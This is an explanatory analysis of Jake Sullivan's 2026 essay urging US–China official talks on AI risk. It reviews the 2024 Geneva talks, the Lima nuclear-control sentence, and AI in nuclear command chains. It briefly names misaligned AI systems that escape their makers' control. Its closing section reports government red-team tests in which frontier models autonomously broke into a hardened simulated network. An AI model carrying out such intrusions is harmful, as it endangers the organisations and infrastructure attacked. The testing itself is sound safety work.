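# Jake Sullivan's January 2026 essay on AI risk and US–China talks

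## What does Sullivan's essay argue?

*China and America Must Get Serious About AI Risk* (2026) is an opinion essay of about 1,200 words that Jake Sullivan wrote for Project Syndicate, which supplies opinion pieces to newspapers around the world. Sullivan, who was US National Security Advisor under President Joe Biden from 2021 to 2025, argues that the United States and China should hold sustained talks between senior officials about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) while they keep competing to lead the field.

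Mint, an Indian business daily, printed the essay on 1 January 2026. The text has a 2025 Project Syndicate copyright line, so the syndicate had probably released it by the end of December. Asialink, a centre at the University of Melbourne, republished it on 11 January, and China.Table, a news briefing on China, ran a version two days later. Arab News, a Saudi daily, also ran it. Editors changed little, but a couple of their changes affect the substance. Sullivan wrote that "with the Chinese government, there is no such thing as low-hanging fruit", a remark about Beijing as a negotiating partner. Arab News replaced the reference to the Chinese government with "in this situation". China.Table used a headline about the two countries needing to "cooperate more closely", a broader request than Sullivan makes, and its summary of the dangers left out AI systems that escape their makers' control.

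Jake Sullivan was President Biden's National Security Advisor, the White House official who coordinates foreign and defence policy for the president. AI was a large part of his last months in the job. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a speech at the National Defense University in October, he launched Biden's National Security Memorandum on AI, a directive to the defence and intelligence agencies. As he left office, he warned in an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that the results of American failure on AI could be "dramatic, and dramatically negative". He now teaches at the Harvard Kennedy School, where he holds a chair in statecraft and world order named after Henry Kissinger, according to the author note on his *Foreign Affairs* essay of May/June 2026. His time in office gave him first-hand knowledge of the 2024 diplomacy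 with China, and also an interest in its being seen as worthwhile.

### The argument in order

Sullivan begins with a precedent from November 2024, when Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. He concedes that the agreement looks easy, since hardly any reasonable person wants to hand nuclear weapons over to AI, but notes that it took more than a year to negotiate. He writes that Beijing distrusts American proposals of this kind, and that by discussing this one China risked revealing a disagreement with Russia, which had opposed similar wording in multilateral bodies. He infers that the two countries can manage a risk together while they compete. He also cites a weaker precedent, a meeting of diplomats and experts in Geneva earlier in 2024. He says it produced no significant results, though the two sides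 did identify areas of risk, which he does not name, that needed further work.

Sullivan draws more from the precedent than it supports. It is good evidence that the two governments can agree on a sentence, and some evidence that China will accept a diplomatic disadvantage to get one. It does not show that the sentence made anyone safer, and Sullivan does not claim that either military changed a procedure because of it. The negotiation also took a year. If that much work yields one sentence that almost nobody opposes in principle, talks may be too slow for a technology he describes as advancing at "breathtaking speed". He recognizes this difficulty and treats it as a reason to begin early.

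Sullivan then describes the dangers of AI. Terrorist groups and other non-state actors could use it to paralyse critical infrastructure with cyberattacks, design new bioweapons, run disinformation campaigns or send lethal drones almost anywhere. The American and Chinese armed forces are adopting AI, which shortens the time people have to make decisions, and an automated system could set off an unintended conflict or escalation. AI-powered trading could crash a market. Sullivan also raises the longer-term risk of misalignment, where an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend. A powerful enough misaligned system could threaten grievous harm to humanity.

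The two governments have a different reason to talk about each danger on Sullivan's list. An accidental clash would involve both armed forces, so neither can remove the danger alone. Each government can do a great deal at home to guard against terrorists, and it needs the other mainly because an attacker can use a model built in either country. Preventing a market crash seems like a job for central banks and financial regulators, not the people who negotiate about nuclear weapons. A misaligned system could hurt both countries, whichever of them had built it. Sullivan offers no incident, study or figure for any of these dangers, which is normal in a newspaper essay, so this part of his case rests on evidence from elsewhere. The list is narrower than the one he gave Axios a year earlier, which included massive disruption of jobs. Leaving jobs out makes sense here, since each government would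 have to deal with unemployment largely on its own.

The United States and China compete above all over frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Building and running these models takes compute, the processing power of very large numbers of advanced chips. The United States has used export controls, which are limits on selling goods or technology abroad, to restrict who gets the chips and hold back Chinese AI. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay hostile to the policy, traces the controls to the ideas that restricting hardware is a way to control AI development and that Washington should exploit "choke point technologies". It names Sullivan as a particular adherent of the choke-point idea.

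Sullivan doesn't mention those American controls in his essay. The only trade restrictions in his account of the rivalry are the limits China placed in autumn 2025 on rare earths, metals used to make chips and other parts of AI systems. He calls those limits "extreme". He does say that he worked hard in office to keep the American lead in AI. A Chinese official reading the essay would probably notice that he mentions only China's controls, and the omission matters because he is asking that official's government to trust an American proposal.

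Sullivan argues that competition between the US and China is "precisely" why diplomacy is essential, and that racing ahead without discussing the risks would be deeply irresponsible. He does not explain how competition makes talks more necessary. The most natural reading is that rivals in a hurry deploy systems sooner, tell each other less and suspect each other more, so each is more likely to mistake the other's accident for an attack. In a 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he similarly said that the US–China relationship requires "deep, intensive diplomatic engagement" and that, with practice, it could withstand even very powerful AI.

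American and Chinese experts already hold unofficial talks, which diplomats call Track 2. The participants are usually academics, business people and retired officials. One such series has run since October 2019 between Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. Xiao Qian, Sun Chenghao and colleagues (2026), in *AI Development, Application and Governance in China and the United States*, a Tsinghua collection in Chinese, count 14 rounds. The two institutions have published an interim report, and each has published three studies of AI terminology so that participants can at least understand what the other side means by a term.

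Sullivan thinks such meetings are valuable and wants them to continue. But he argues that "there is no substitute for direct government-to-government engagement", even if it starts small. He doesn't say why, but one reason is that a professor cannot commit a defence ministry to anything or warn another government about a secret programme. The Tsinghua group seems to see the two roles similarly, since Xiao and colleagues offer the experience of their dialogue as material for the official talks that the two governments agreed in May 2026 to hold.

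Sullivan then turns to the comparison with nuclear arms control. Arms control means agreed limits on how many weapons states have, what kind they are, and where they are deployed. Diplomats distinguish it from risk reduction, which makes accidents and miscalculation less likely without limiting weapons, through practices such as a hotline between capitals or advance notice of a missile test. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recounts a recent AI example. After President Donald Trump met Xi in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a protocol on best practices for keeping AI models away from non-state actors. A protocol like that would be risk reduction, because neither country would have to give up a weapon or stop building a model.

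Sullivan finds the nuclear comparison partly right. Superpowers are responsible for managing dangerous technologies, he writes, and Washington and Moscow reached arms control agreements even at the height of the Cold War. He then lists five ways in which AI is different:

- Checking compliance is harder, because inspectors can count missiles more easily than algorithms.
- AI is more thoroughly dual use, that is, it serves both civilian and military, or both helpful and harmful, purposes. The same model can speed up research and help someone kill.
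- The threats come from non-state actors and from misaligned systems as well as from states.
- Private companies, many of them in competition with each other, drive American development.
- Experts disagree about how far and how fast AI will advance.

Sullivan concludes that AI needs "more innovative approaches than arms control", but he does not say what those approaches might be. The gap is noticeable because the essay spends a quarter of its length arguing that arms control is inadequate.

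Sullivan ends by arguing that the two governments should start on risk reduction immediately, because nuclear arms control took years to devise and decades of diplomacy to maintain, and AI diplomacy is at the opening stage of something as ambitious. This conflicts somewhat with the last of the five differences. If nobody knows what AI will be able to do in five years, a government might reasonably wait until it knows what it is negotiating about. To answer this, Sullivan has to argue that starting too late is a worse mistake than starting too early. An early start wastes some meetings if AI advances slowly, but a late start may leave officials no time if it advances quickly. He comes close to this argument when he writes that he tried in office to prepare the government for every scenario, but he never sets it out.

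### Premises and conclusion

Sullivan argues that the United States and China should begin official talks on AI risk now and keep them going. His argument is based on three general premises. He holds that the two countries are the only AI superpowers, that the dangers of AI are growing and threaten both of them, and that official talks can reduce those dangers. The individual steps of the argument also depend on narrower assumptions, and he supports some of these much better than others.

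| Step in the argument | What has to be true for it to work | Support that Sullivan gives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The rivals can manage AI risk together | Agreement on words is a sign that agreement on practice is within reach | The 2024 statement and the Geneva meeting |
| The dangers call for talks between the two | Neither country can deal with them well enough alone | Examples, without evidence |
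| Competition makes talks more necessary | Racing adds to the dangers, and a country can talk without giving up the race | The 2024 statement and his time in office |
| Track 2 is not enough | Governments can settle things with each other that private experts cannot | None |
| Arms control is a partial guide | Some of the nuclear experience carries over despite the differences | Cold War agreements |
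| Talks should start at once | Useful work can begin before anyone knows how AI will develop | The time that nuclear arms control took |

The premise about two superpowers explains why Sullivan wants talks between two governments rather than among all of them. It has held up through 2026, at least by his own estimate. At a Harvard forum in October, he put the American lead at the frontier at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). With a gap that small, neither country could make the world safe by being careful on its own. Sullivan's fourth difference limits the premise, though. If companies build AI, two governments can reach an agreement and still be unable to carry it out, unless each can bind the firms on its territory.

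The premise that the dangers are shared and growing creates the most urgency. A reader can accept it while rejecting some of the dangers Sullivan lists. Someone who thinks misalignment is far-fetched, for example, can still want the two armed forces to talk about accidents, and someone who doubts that AI will help terrorists much may still worry about cyberattacks. The conclusion follows as long as one serious danger is real and neither country can handle it alone.

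The essay's argument depends much more on the claim that official talks can reduce the dangers, and that claim has little support. The 2024 statement is relevant to whether the two governments can agree, but it offers little evidence on whether their agreements change what soldiers, companies or laboratories do. A reader could accept everything else in the essay and still think the talks would be harmless but useless.

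A tougher sceptic might argue that the talks could do harm. They could reveal weaknesses in one side's AI systems to the other. One side could prolong them while it caught up, or a government could cite them as a reason for doing nothing at home. Sullivan's argument therefore needs an unstated fourth premise, that these risks are small compared with the benefits. He never discusses the risks. He may have thought them slight for talks that begin modestly, which would be a fair reply, but it gets weaker as the talks become more serious and the officials have more to tell each other.

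### What he asks for and what he leaves out

Stripped of its reasons, the essay contains these requests:

- direct talks between the two governments on the risks of AI
- officials of senior rank to conduct them
- a sustained series of meetings, which may be modest at first
- an immediate start
- discussion of what AI could do for shared problems too, with climate change and public health as his examples
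- Track 2 meetings to continue alongside
- a wider range of participants than in arms control, because private companies build the technology.

Sullivan's proposals would not require either country to slow or pause AI development or cap the power of its models, and he expects both to keep competing for the lead. He offers no treaty text and no way for each country to check that the other is keeping an agreement. He does not name a forum for the talks or a department to lead them on either side. He lists dangers without saying which the officials should discuss first, and terrorism, military accidents and market crashes would each require different people at the talks. He does not suggest that Washington relax its chip controls in return for Chinese cooperation, or say what it should offer instead.

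Some of this vagueness is probably deliberate. A detailed plan from a former official would give both governments something to reject, and Sullivan's account of 2024 suggests that in his experience even a single sentence takes patient work. The vagueness also makes it hard to show that his proposal has failed, since almost any meeting could count as a modest start. The words "sustained" and "senior-level" set a stricter standard. One session between mid-ranking diplomats, with no date set for another, would leave the two countries roughly where they were after Geneva in 2024, and Sullivan wrote the essay because he thought that was not enough.

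## What had Washington and Beijing agreed by the end of 2024?

By the end of 2024, the American and Chinese governments had agreed to hold talks on AI and had held one round. They had also backed each other's AI resolutions at the United Nations and declared that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. None of these steps created a legal duty. Sullivan bases his case on the nuclear declaration and the round of talks. Published accounts support some of his points, but his own word is the only evidence for others.

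### The Woodside summit

Biden and Xi met on 15 November 2023 in Woodside, near San Francisco. The main results were renewed high-level military contacts and renewed cooperation against the drug trade, while AI was a smaller item. According to the White House's published summary, *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), the leaders "affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems" and to improve AI safety through talks between the two governments.

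Washington had announced talks about the dangers of AI, but Beijing described the same talks as being about AI in general. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023) lists government talks on AI among areas for dialogue and cooperation, next to a working group on narcotics, without mentioning risk or safety. Xi spoke of AI as a field of common interest, like climate change. He also told Biden that American export controls, investment screening and sanctions seriously hurt China's legitimate interests. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a think tank in Washington, called the AI result modest and pointed out that nobody had settled what form the talks would take or what they would cover.

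Earlier that month, both governments had signed the Bletchley declaration, a text from a British summit on AI safety that covers risks in cybersecurity, biotechnology and misinformation, according to *U.S. and China Seek AI Agreement*. That summit involved dozens of other countries, and at Woodside the two governments also promised to discuss such risks directly with each other.

### Geneva, May 2024

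The promised talks took place in Geneva six months later, on 14 May 2024. Each government published a list of attendees. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) gives the American list, and Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, translated the Chinese foreign ministry's readout.

| | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- |
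| Leaders | Tarun Chhabra, senior director for technology and national security at the White House; Seth Center, acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology at the State Department | Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania |
| Other bodies present | Department of Commerce | Ministries of science and of industry, the economic planning agency, the internet regulator, and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office |
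| Stated aim | Safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and open lines of communication about risk | A leading role for the United Nations in governing AI |
| Complaint | China's misuse of AI | American restrictions on Chinese AI |

Neither list includes a defence ministry or a military officer, so any discussion of weapons would have taken place without the people who would have to change how those weapons work. Brookings describes the meeting as focused on military uses of AI, but that is doubtful given the lists, and neither government mentioned military AI in its summary.

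The usual explanation for the talks' limited results is that the two delegations had different aims. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, writes that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted Washington to lift its export controls. Brookings gives a similar account and adds that the conversation drifted into politics and trade as a result. Tong Zhao, a specialist on Chinese nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told the South China Morning Post (2024) that China also hoped to gain insight and influence from international discussions of AI and to appear as a responsible power ready to lead.

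The mismatch account has some merit, but the lists of participants complicate it. A diplomat led China's delegation, but it included the internet regulator and the science and industry ministries, which deal with AI at home. Chhabra and Center were policy officials, not engineers. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written ahead of the talks planned for 2026, criticizes the channel for relying on generalist diplomats and White House staff instead of institutions with technical knowledge of frontier models and authority over them. These accounts agree that some participants lacked the right expertise but disagree about which ones. All of them come from American institutions, so they don't include the Chinese delegation's view of what went wrong.

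The published summaries show that the two governments each praised the tone of the talks but did not address each other's points. Keaten and Chan's (2024) Associated Press report, *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China*, led with the exchange of complaints. The only substantive point that the Chinese summary attributes to both sides is that AI brings both opportunities and risks. Geopolitechs concluded that there was very limited consensus and no material outcome.

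Sullivan says the two sides identified areas of risk, but neither government's summary includes them. The delegations may well have drawn up a list in private, and Sullivan, as the president's top security official, would have known about it. But an outsider can't check how long it was or whether the two sides understood it the same way.

### Why there was no second round

After the Geneva talks, Geopolitechs predicted a second round because both governments had spoken of continuing. In August 2024 Sullivan went to Beijing to see Wang Yi, China's foreign minister and the Communist Party's senior foreign policy official. According to *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, they agreed to hold the second round "at an appropriate time", without committing to a date. It had not taken place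 when Biden left office in January 2025.

Export controls are the most likely obstacle to further talks. A week after the Geneva meeting, analysts at RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, warned that the dispute over the controls could derail later talks, because officials cannot separate discussions of AI from the rest of the relationship. At the August meeting, Wang again urged the United States to stop suppressing Chinese technology. Washington was not prepared to allow chip sales in exchange for safety promises, so Chinese diplomats were unlikely to get from a second round what they had failed to get from the first.

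The American election in November made matters worse, because Chinese officials had reason to wait and see who would win. Asia Society reports that after the change of president, both the Geneva channel and the State Department post that Center had held disappeared, mainly because neither was based in an institution with technical standing. This plausibly explains why the channel ended in 2025, but not the eight months before then, when the American officials who had led the talks still worked for Biden. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a 2026 newsletter article from AI Safety in China, describes the whole period after Geneva as a two-year freeze in direct engagement on AI safety.

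*U.S. and China Seek AI Agreement* quotes Helen Toner, an analyst at Georgetown University and a former OpenAI board member, as saying at the time that the real test of the talks would be whether they continued. The Geneva talks failed that test, but Sullivan argues in his essay that the meeting was an important step simply because it happened. That is a lower standard than the "sustained" diplomacy he now asks for.

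### The United Nations resolutions

The two governments found agreement easier at the United Nations. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI for sustainable development, and in July it adopted a Chinese one on helping countries, especially poorer ones, build their own AI capabilities. Each country co-sponsored the other's resolution. Both presidents later cited this mutual support as part of the groundwork for their nuclear declaration, according to the White House summary of their Lima meeting.

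Supporting each other's resolutions was a courtesy between rivals, and it required little of either government. General Assembly resolutions like these are not binding, and the American text applies only to non-military AI. Beijing endorsed Washington's preferred theme of safety, and Washington endorsed Beijing's preferred theme of development, without either changing anything at home. The exchange suggests that Beijing did not object to the word "safety" as such. Military AI proved a harder subject at a summit in South Korea soon afterwards.

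### China stays out of the Seoul text

On 9 and 10 September 2024, representatives of 96 countries met in Seoul for the second summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). They produced a "Blueprint for Action" containing 20 paragraphs of non-binding principles. According to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit*, 61 countries endorsed it, including the United States, and 30 did not, including China. Lee reported for Reuters in *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out* that China had endorsed a vaguer "call to action" in The Hague a year earlier.

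REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024), the text of the blueprint, covers nuclear weapons in part of one paragraph. The endorsing states call it especially crucial that humans control and take part in every action "critical to informing and executing" a government's decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had used almost exactly the same words about their own arsenals in 2022, in a joint paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In its review of nuclear policy that year, the Pentagon similarly promised to keep a human "in the loop". The British government had separately promised that human political control of its nuclear weapons would continue whatever use it made of AI.

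China's decision to stay out of the 20-paragraph Seoul blueprint does not necessarily mean that it rejected human control of nuclear weapons, although headlines such as AFP's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) gave that impression. China may have objected to any of the paragraphs, or to the document's origins. The blueprint contains nuclear language that three Western nuclear powers had written, and it acknowledges an American declaration on military AI among the initiatives that states should build on. China prefers to handle such matters through the United Nations. Still, GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* noted that the White House had earlier disclosed a Chinese refusal to make a commitment in this area, so China's decision in Seoul fitted a pattern.

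### What the presidents said in Lima

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents on 16 November 2024, at a summit of Pacific economies in Lima, Peru, when Biden had 65 days left in office. Each government published its own account of the meeting. Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* sets the two side by side. The next day, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs added a longer explanation, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024). The English wording on AI and nuclear weapons compares as follows.

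| Subject | White House readout | Main Chinese readout | Chinese overview, a day later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear weapons | "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Same words, except "stressed" in place of "affirmed" | Same words as the White House, including "affirmed" |
| Risks of AI systems | "address the risks of AI systems, improve AI safety" | Absent | "deal with risks of AI systems, make AI safer" |
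| Military AI | "develop AI technology in the military field in a prudent and responsible manner" | Absent | "adopt a prudent and responsible attitude when developing AI for the military domain" |

The wording on nuclear weapons matches so closely that the two teams must have agreed on the sentence in advance. The main Chinese readout gives less detail on the rest. It includes the presidents' support for international cooperation and "AI for good and for all", but not Xi's acceptance of any language about the risks of AI systems or about AI in the armed forces. Beijing published those points the following day, where fewer people would look for them.

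In the White House version, the sentence on nuclear weapons does not mention AI. It comes between a sentence on AI safety and one on military AI, so readers have to infer the connection from the sentences around it. The Chinese original, as reported by Han and Yang of the state news agency Xinhua, makes the connection a little more explicit by putting the nuclear clause at the end of a long sentence about AI governance. The clause literally means that humans should continue to control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

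In Lima, each government published its own summary, chose what to put around the shared sentence, and signed nothing. Sullivan calls this the presidents' "first substantive joint statement" on the national-security risks of AI, but a joint statement is strictly a single text issued under both governments' names, so that neither can later claim the other misreported it. He was more exact on the day, when he told reporters that the point would be "stated as an agreement in our readout", according to the White House transcript of his press briefing. His later phrase is fair about the substance, since both governments attribute the same commitment to both presidents, but it makes the agreement sound more formal than it was.

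The Lima sentence has no legal force. It was not part of a treaty, and it came with no procedure for complaints or for checking compliance. This matters mainly if either country changes its mind, because a later president could drop the policy without breaking any law or giving notice. A reporter asked Sullivan whether he had any assurance that Donald Trump, who had just won the election, would implement the agreement. "No, obviously not," he answered. He hoped the new team would carry some of the work forward, and said it would make its own decisions.

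Brookings goes further and argues that Lima was not a formal agreement. In its account, neither president made his restraint depend on the other's. Each thought it wise to keep humans in charge for his own reasons, and the negotiators settled only when and in what setting the two would say so. This is probably right about the content of the policy, but it makes the negotiation sound easier than it seems to have been, because Beijing had long declined to make that statement in any setting.

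### Why one sentence took more than a year

Sullivan's figure of more than a year means that, by his account, the Americans had raised the idea by the Woodside summit at the latest, because Lima came only one year and one day later. Woodside was six months before the Geneva talks. When a reporter in Lima asked whether the Chinese position had moved, his answer also suggested that the idea dated back to Woodside: "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today." AI Safety in China credits the Geneva dialogue with producing the later agreement. Geneva may have helped, and both governments described the Lima language as building on their dialogue about AI, but the proposal was older than the talks, and the people in Geneva were not responsible for nuclear weapons.

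Sullivan attributes the delay partly to Chinese suspicion of American risk-reduction proposals, but doesn't explain that suspicion. It probably stems in part from the difference in size between the two arsenals. RSIS cites an early 2024 estimate that China had about 500 nuclear warheads, up from 350 in 2021, against 3,708 in the American stockpile. The country with the smaller force has some reason to fear that talks about how it controls its weapons will expose weaknesses or lead to demands that it stop building more. China had also suspended arms control talks, the two countries' regular forum, in July 2024 in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. According to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, the Lima agreement followed months of reported Chinese resistance to any engagement on nuclear arms.

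The other difficulty, according to Sullivan, was that Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies and Beijing was reluctant to differ with Moscow in public. He does not name those bodies, but the Seoul summit can't have been one of them, since its organisers had excluded Russia over its invasion of Ukraine, as DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* reported. His explanation is plausible, and if he is right, Xi accepted a small diplomatic disadvantage by agreeing in Lima. But it is an American negotiator's interpretation of Chinese motives, and when asked in Lima how Beijing had come to agree, Sullivan said that he couldn't speak to its decision-making.

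Several differences may explain why China accepted in November what it had declined in September. The November sentence was narrower. In Seoul, governments endorsed human control over all critical actions that inform or carry out a nuclear decision, while in Lima the presidents mentioned only the decision. Xi also didn't have to sign a document or join a large group of American allies. He made the statement as Biden's equal, which is how Beijing likes its relationship with Washington to appear, and he made it while signalling that he was ready to work with Biden's successor. Zhao's point about China wanting the image of a responsible power would also fit. These explanations are compatible, and nobody outside the Chinese leadership can say how much each one mattered.

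In Lima, at least, a dispute over chips did not stop the two presidents from agreeing on the nuclear sentence, which supports Sullivan's broader thesis. Xi complained at the meeting about American restrictions on technology. Sullivan defended them to reporters the same afternoon, saying that the United States would keep limiting China's access to the most advanced chips and chipmaking machines.

### Where AI could enter nuclear command and control

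Nuclear command and control is the system of people, sensors, communications and procedures through which a government orders the use of nuclear weapons or holds them back. Following the steps from the first sign of an attack to a launch shows how much of this system the phrase "human control over the decision" covers.

Early warning comes first. Satellites detect the heat of rocket engines, radars track objects in flight, and software picks out the signals that need attention. AI could sort these signals faster than people can and might catch a launch they would miss, but it could also report an attack that isn't happening. This danger is older than modern AI. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had to judge for himself that the alarm was false.

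Analysts then combine the warning with intelligence about troop movements, intercepted messages and the state of the crisis to estimate who is attacking, with what, and why. An AI system could do much of this combining. It might base its conclusions on patterns from exercises and past crises, because there has been no large nuclear war for it to learn from. The analysts might not be able to tell how it reached those conclusions.

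Next, advisers put options before the leader. An AI system could rank possible responses and predict how the enemy would react to each. A missile fired from another continent takes about half an hour to arrive, and detection and analysis take up much of that time, so the leader may have only minutes to choose. People in a hurry tend to accept what a machine recommends, which psychologists call automation bias. If the warning and the assessment also came from AI, a president who approves the top option on the list has formally made the decision, but it is unclear how much control that amounts to.

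After the leader gives an order, officers check that it is genuine, pass it along, and carry it out at a missile silo, on a submarine or in an aircraft. AI could route orders through damaged networks, assign weapons to targets, or detect attempts to forge an order. An error at this stage could send an order the leader never gave or garble a real one.

| Step | Does the Lima sentence cover it? | Does the Seoul wording cover it? |
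| --- | --- | --- |
| Early warning | No | Yes, where the action is critical to informing the decision |
| Analysis | No | Yes, on the same condition |
| Advice to the leader | Only if "control" means more than giving approval | Yes, on the same condition |
| Decision to launch | Yes | Yes |
| Transmission and execution | Not clearly | Yes, where the action is critical to executing the decision |

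The Lima sentence rules out the scenario that most people imagine, in which a machine decides to fire, but it doesn't cover the steps where armed forces have the strongest reasons to use AI. Even the REAIM wording from Seoul would not keep AI out of those steps. It requires human control and involvement, but elsewhere the endorsing governments list better situational awareness and greater accuracy among the benefits that AI may bring to armed forces. Having a person check an AI system's warning against a second source would satisfy the requirement. Unlike the Lima wording, though, the REAIM wording would give others grounds to ask a government that accepted it how its early-warning officers check the software's output.

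Neither government has defined "human control" in its Lima text. One hard case is a system that a leader sets up in advance. The Soviet Union built a network called Perimeter to get launch orders through to its missiles even if an attack had killed the leadership. By most accounts, a few officers in a bunker had to take the last step. If a government replaced those officers with software, it could argue that a human had made the decision beforehand by switching the system on. The Lima sentence doesn't settle whether that argument would be acceptable, and a second round of talks could have taken up questions like this.

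### How much the sentence is worth

Critics can fairly say that the two presidents promised not to do something that neither was planning to do. Sullivan conceded as much in Lima when a reporter asked about machines taking over nuclear decisions, saying, "I don't believe there is an imminent risk of that." For the United States, the statement repeated existing policy in a weaker form. The American promise of 2022 covered informing and executing a decision as well as taking it, and rules that accompanied Biden's National Security Memorandum in October 2024 had applied that broader standard to federal agencies' use of AI. The statement therefore required no change from American officials, or from Chinese officials if China's practice was already the same.

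Secrecy strengthens the critics' case. Outsiders can't see inside either country's command system, so a government that broke the promise would probably not be caught. If a government gives up nothing by making a promise, and others can't check whether it is kept, the promise is weak evidence of how the government will behave.

In Lima, Sullivan defended the agreement by saying that "you need to start somewhere". Two nuclear powers with strong AI industries had been unable to reach "a meeting of the minds on basically anything in those spaces", and he saw this as a long-term strategic risk even if no machine was about to take charge. On this view, the agreement's content matters less than the practice of reaching one. He presented it as a foundation for working together on nuclear risk reduction and AI safety, but said he was "not projecting that there will be further steps" and that the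 choice lay with Beijing.

The better argument for the sentence is mainly about the future. Governments find it easier to give up an option before they have built anything that depends on it. Once an armed force has spent years on an automated system, it has budgets and careers to protect, and a ban would mean dismantling the system. Such a system also has more support than Sullivan suggests when he writes that hardly any reasonable person would defend the idea. In 2019 two American nuclear specialists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued in print that the United States should consider an AI-based system able to direct a nuclear response, because faster weapons were leaving presidents too little time. The same pressure could grow in China, whose smaller arsenal is more exposed to a surprise attack. An officer in either country who opposes such a system can now cite the president's words.

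The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear powers: the United States, Britain, France, China and Russia. The first three had made their commitment in 2022. The Public's Radio's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024), an NPR report, noted that China had never made such a statement before Lima. China's statement left Russia as the only one of the five without a commitment. That puts some diplomatic pressure on Moscow, though China's version is the narrowest of the four, and nuclear-armed governments outside the treaty, such as India, Pakistan and North Korea, were not part of the exchange.

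On balance, the Lima sentence looks like a weak norm worth having. It sets a public standard where a failure would be worst, and agreeing to it was awkward enough for China that Beijing probably did not regard it as meaningless. But it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the two governments did nothing in 2024 to extend it to warning, analysis or advice. They had no working group on the subject and no agreed definition to hand to their successors. When Asia Society looked ahead to the 2026 talks, it still described Lima as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

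## How strong is the evidence for the dangers Sullivan lists?

The sentence Biden and Xi agreed on in Lima covers a small part of one danger on Sullivan's list. The evidence for the other dangers is very uneven. Tests from December 2026 show that the best AI models can break into a well-secured computer network without human help, but the case for a market crash caused by AI trading relies mostly on theory and on accidents with older software.

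Sullivan wants the US and China to hold talks, so a real danger supports his case only if it threatens both countries and talks would reduce it.

### Cyberattacks by non-state groups

Sullivan fears that terrorists could use AI to paralyse critical infrastructure, such as a power grid. They would need a capable model without working safeguards. Given a target, the model would search for weaknesses, take over one computer, and use what it found there to reach others. To cause a blackout, the group would then have to move from the office network to the equipment that runs the power station. Skilled hackers can already do this. The worry is that AI would let a group without skilled hackers do it too, cheaply and against many targets at once.

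The best evidence on the middle stages comes from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI is the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. Zero Energy is its simulation of the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. In many earlier tests of this kind, the builders planted a chain of weaknesses for a model to find. AISI planted none in Zero Energy, and the British government's cyber agency helped review the network's security design. Each model started on a computer that could reach the network, had no passwords for it, and was told only to gain administrator control of the research systems.

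Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke through AISI's hardened cyber range in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models formed theories about the defences, designed experiments to test them, and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations. In response, the British cyber agency told organisations to reassess their resilience, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The five hours in that headline is well below the model's median time.

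These abilities are recent. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish an earlier and much easier AISI simulation, succeeding in only 3 of 10 attempts. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated that, as of February, the length of the hacking tasks models could complete reliably was doubling every 4.7 months. Three months earlier, AISI had put the doubling time at eight months.

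The AISI result has several weaknesses as evidence about real attacks. Zero Energy had automated protection but no people watching for intruders. One Windows security feature was off, the software lacked the latest fixes, and a set-up error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The network was also small and used none of the cloud services that most companies rely on. In other ways, the test may have been harder than a real attack, since real companies have forgotten old machines and careless staff. The lack of human defenders is also not entirely unrealistic, because real staff can miss intruders. The US cybersecurity agency CISA sends "red teams" to attack organisations with their permission. *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the red teams got deep into both networks, and that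 only one organisation's staff caught and contained the initial break-in.

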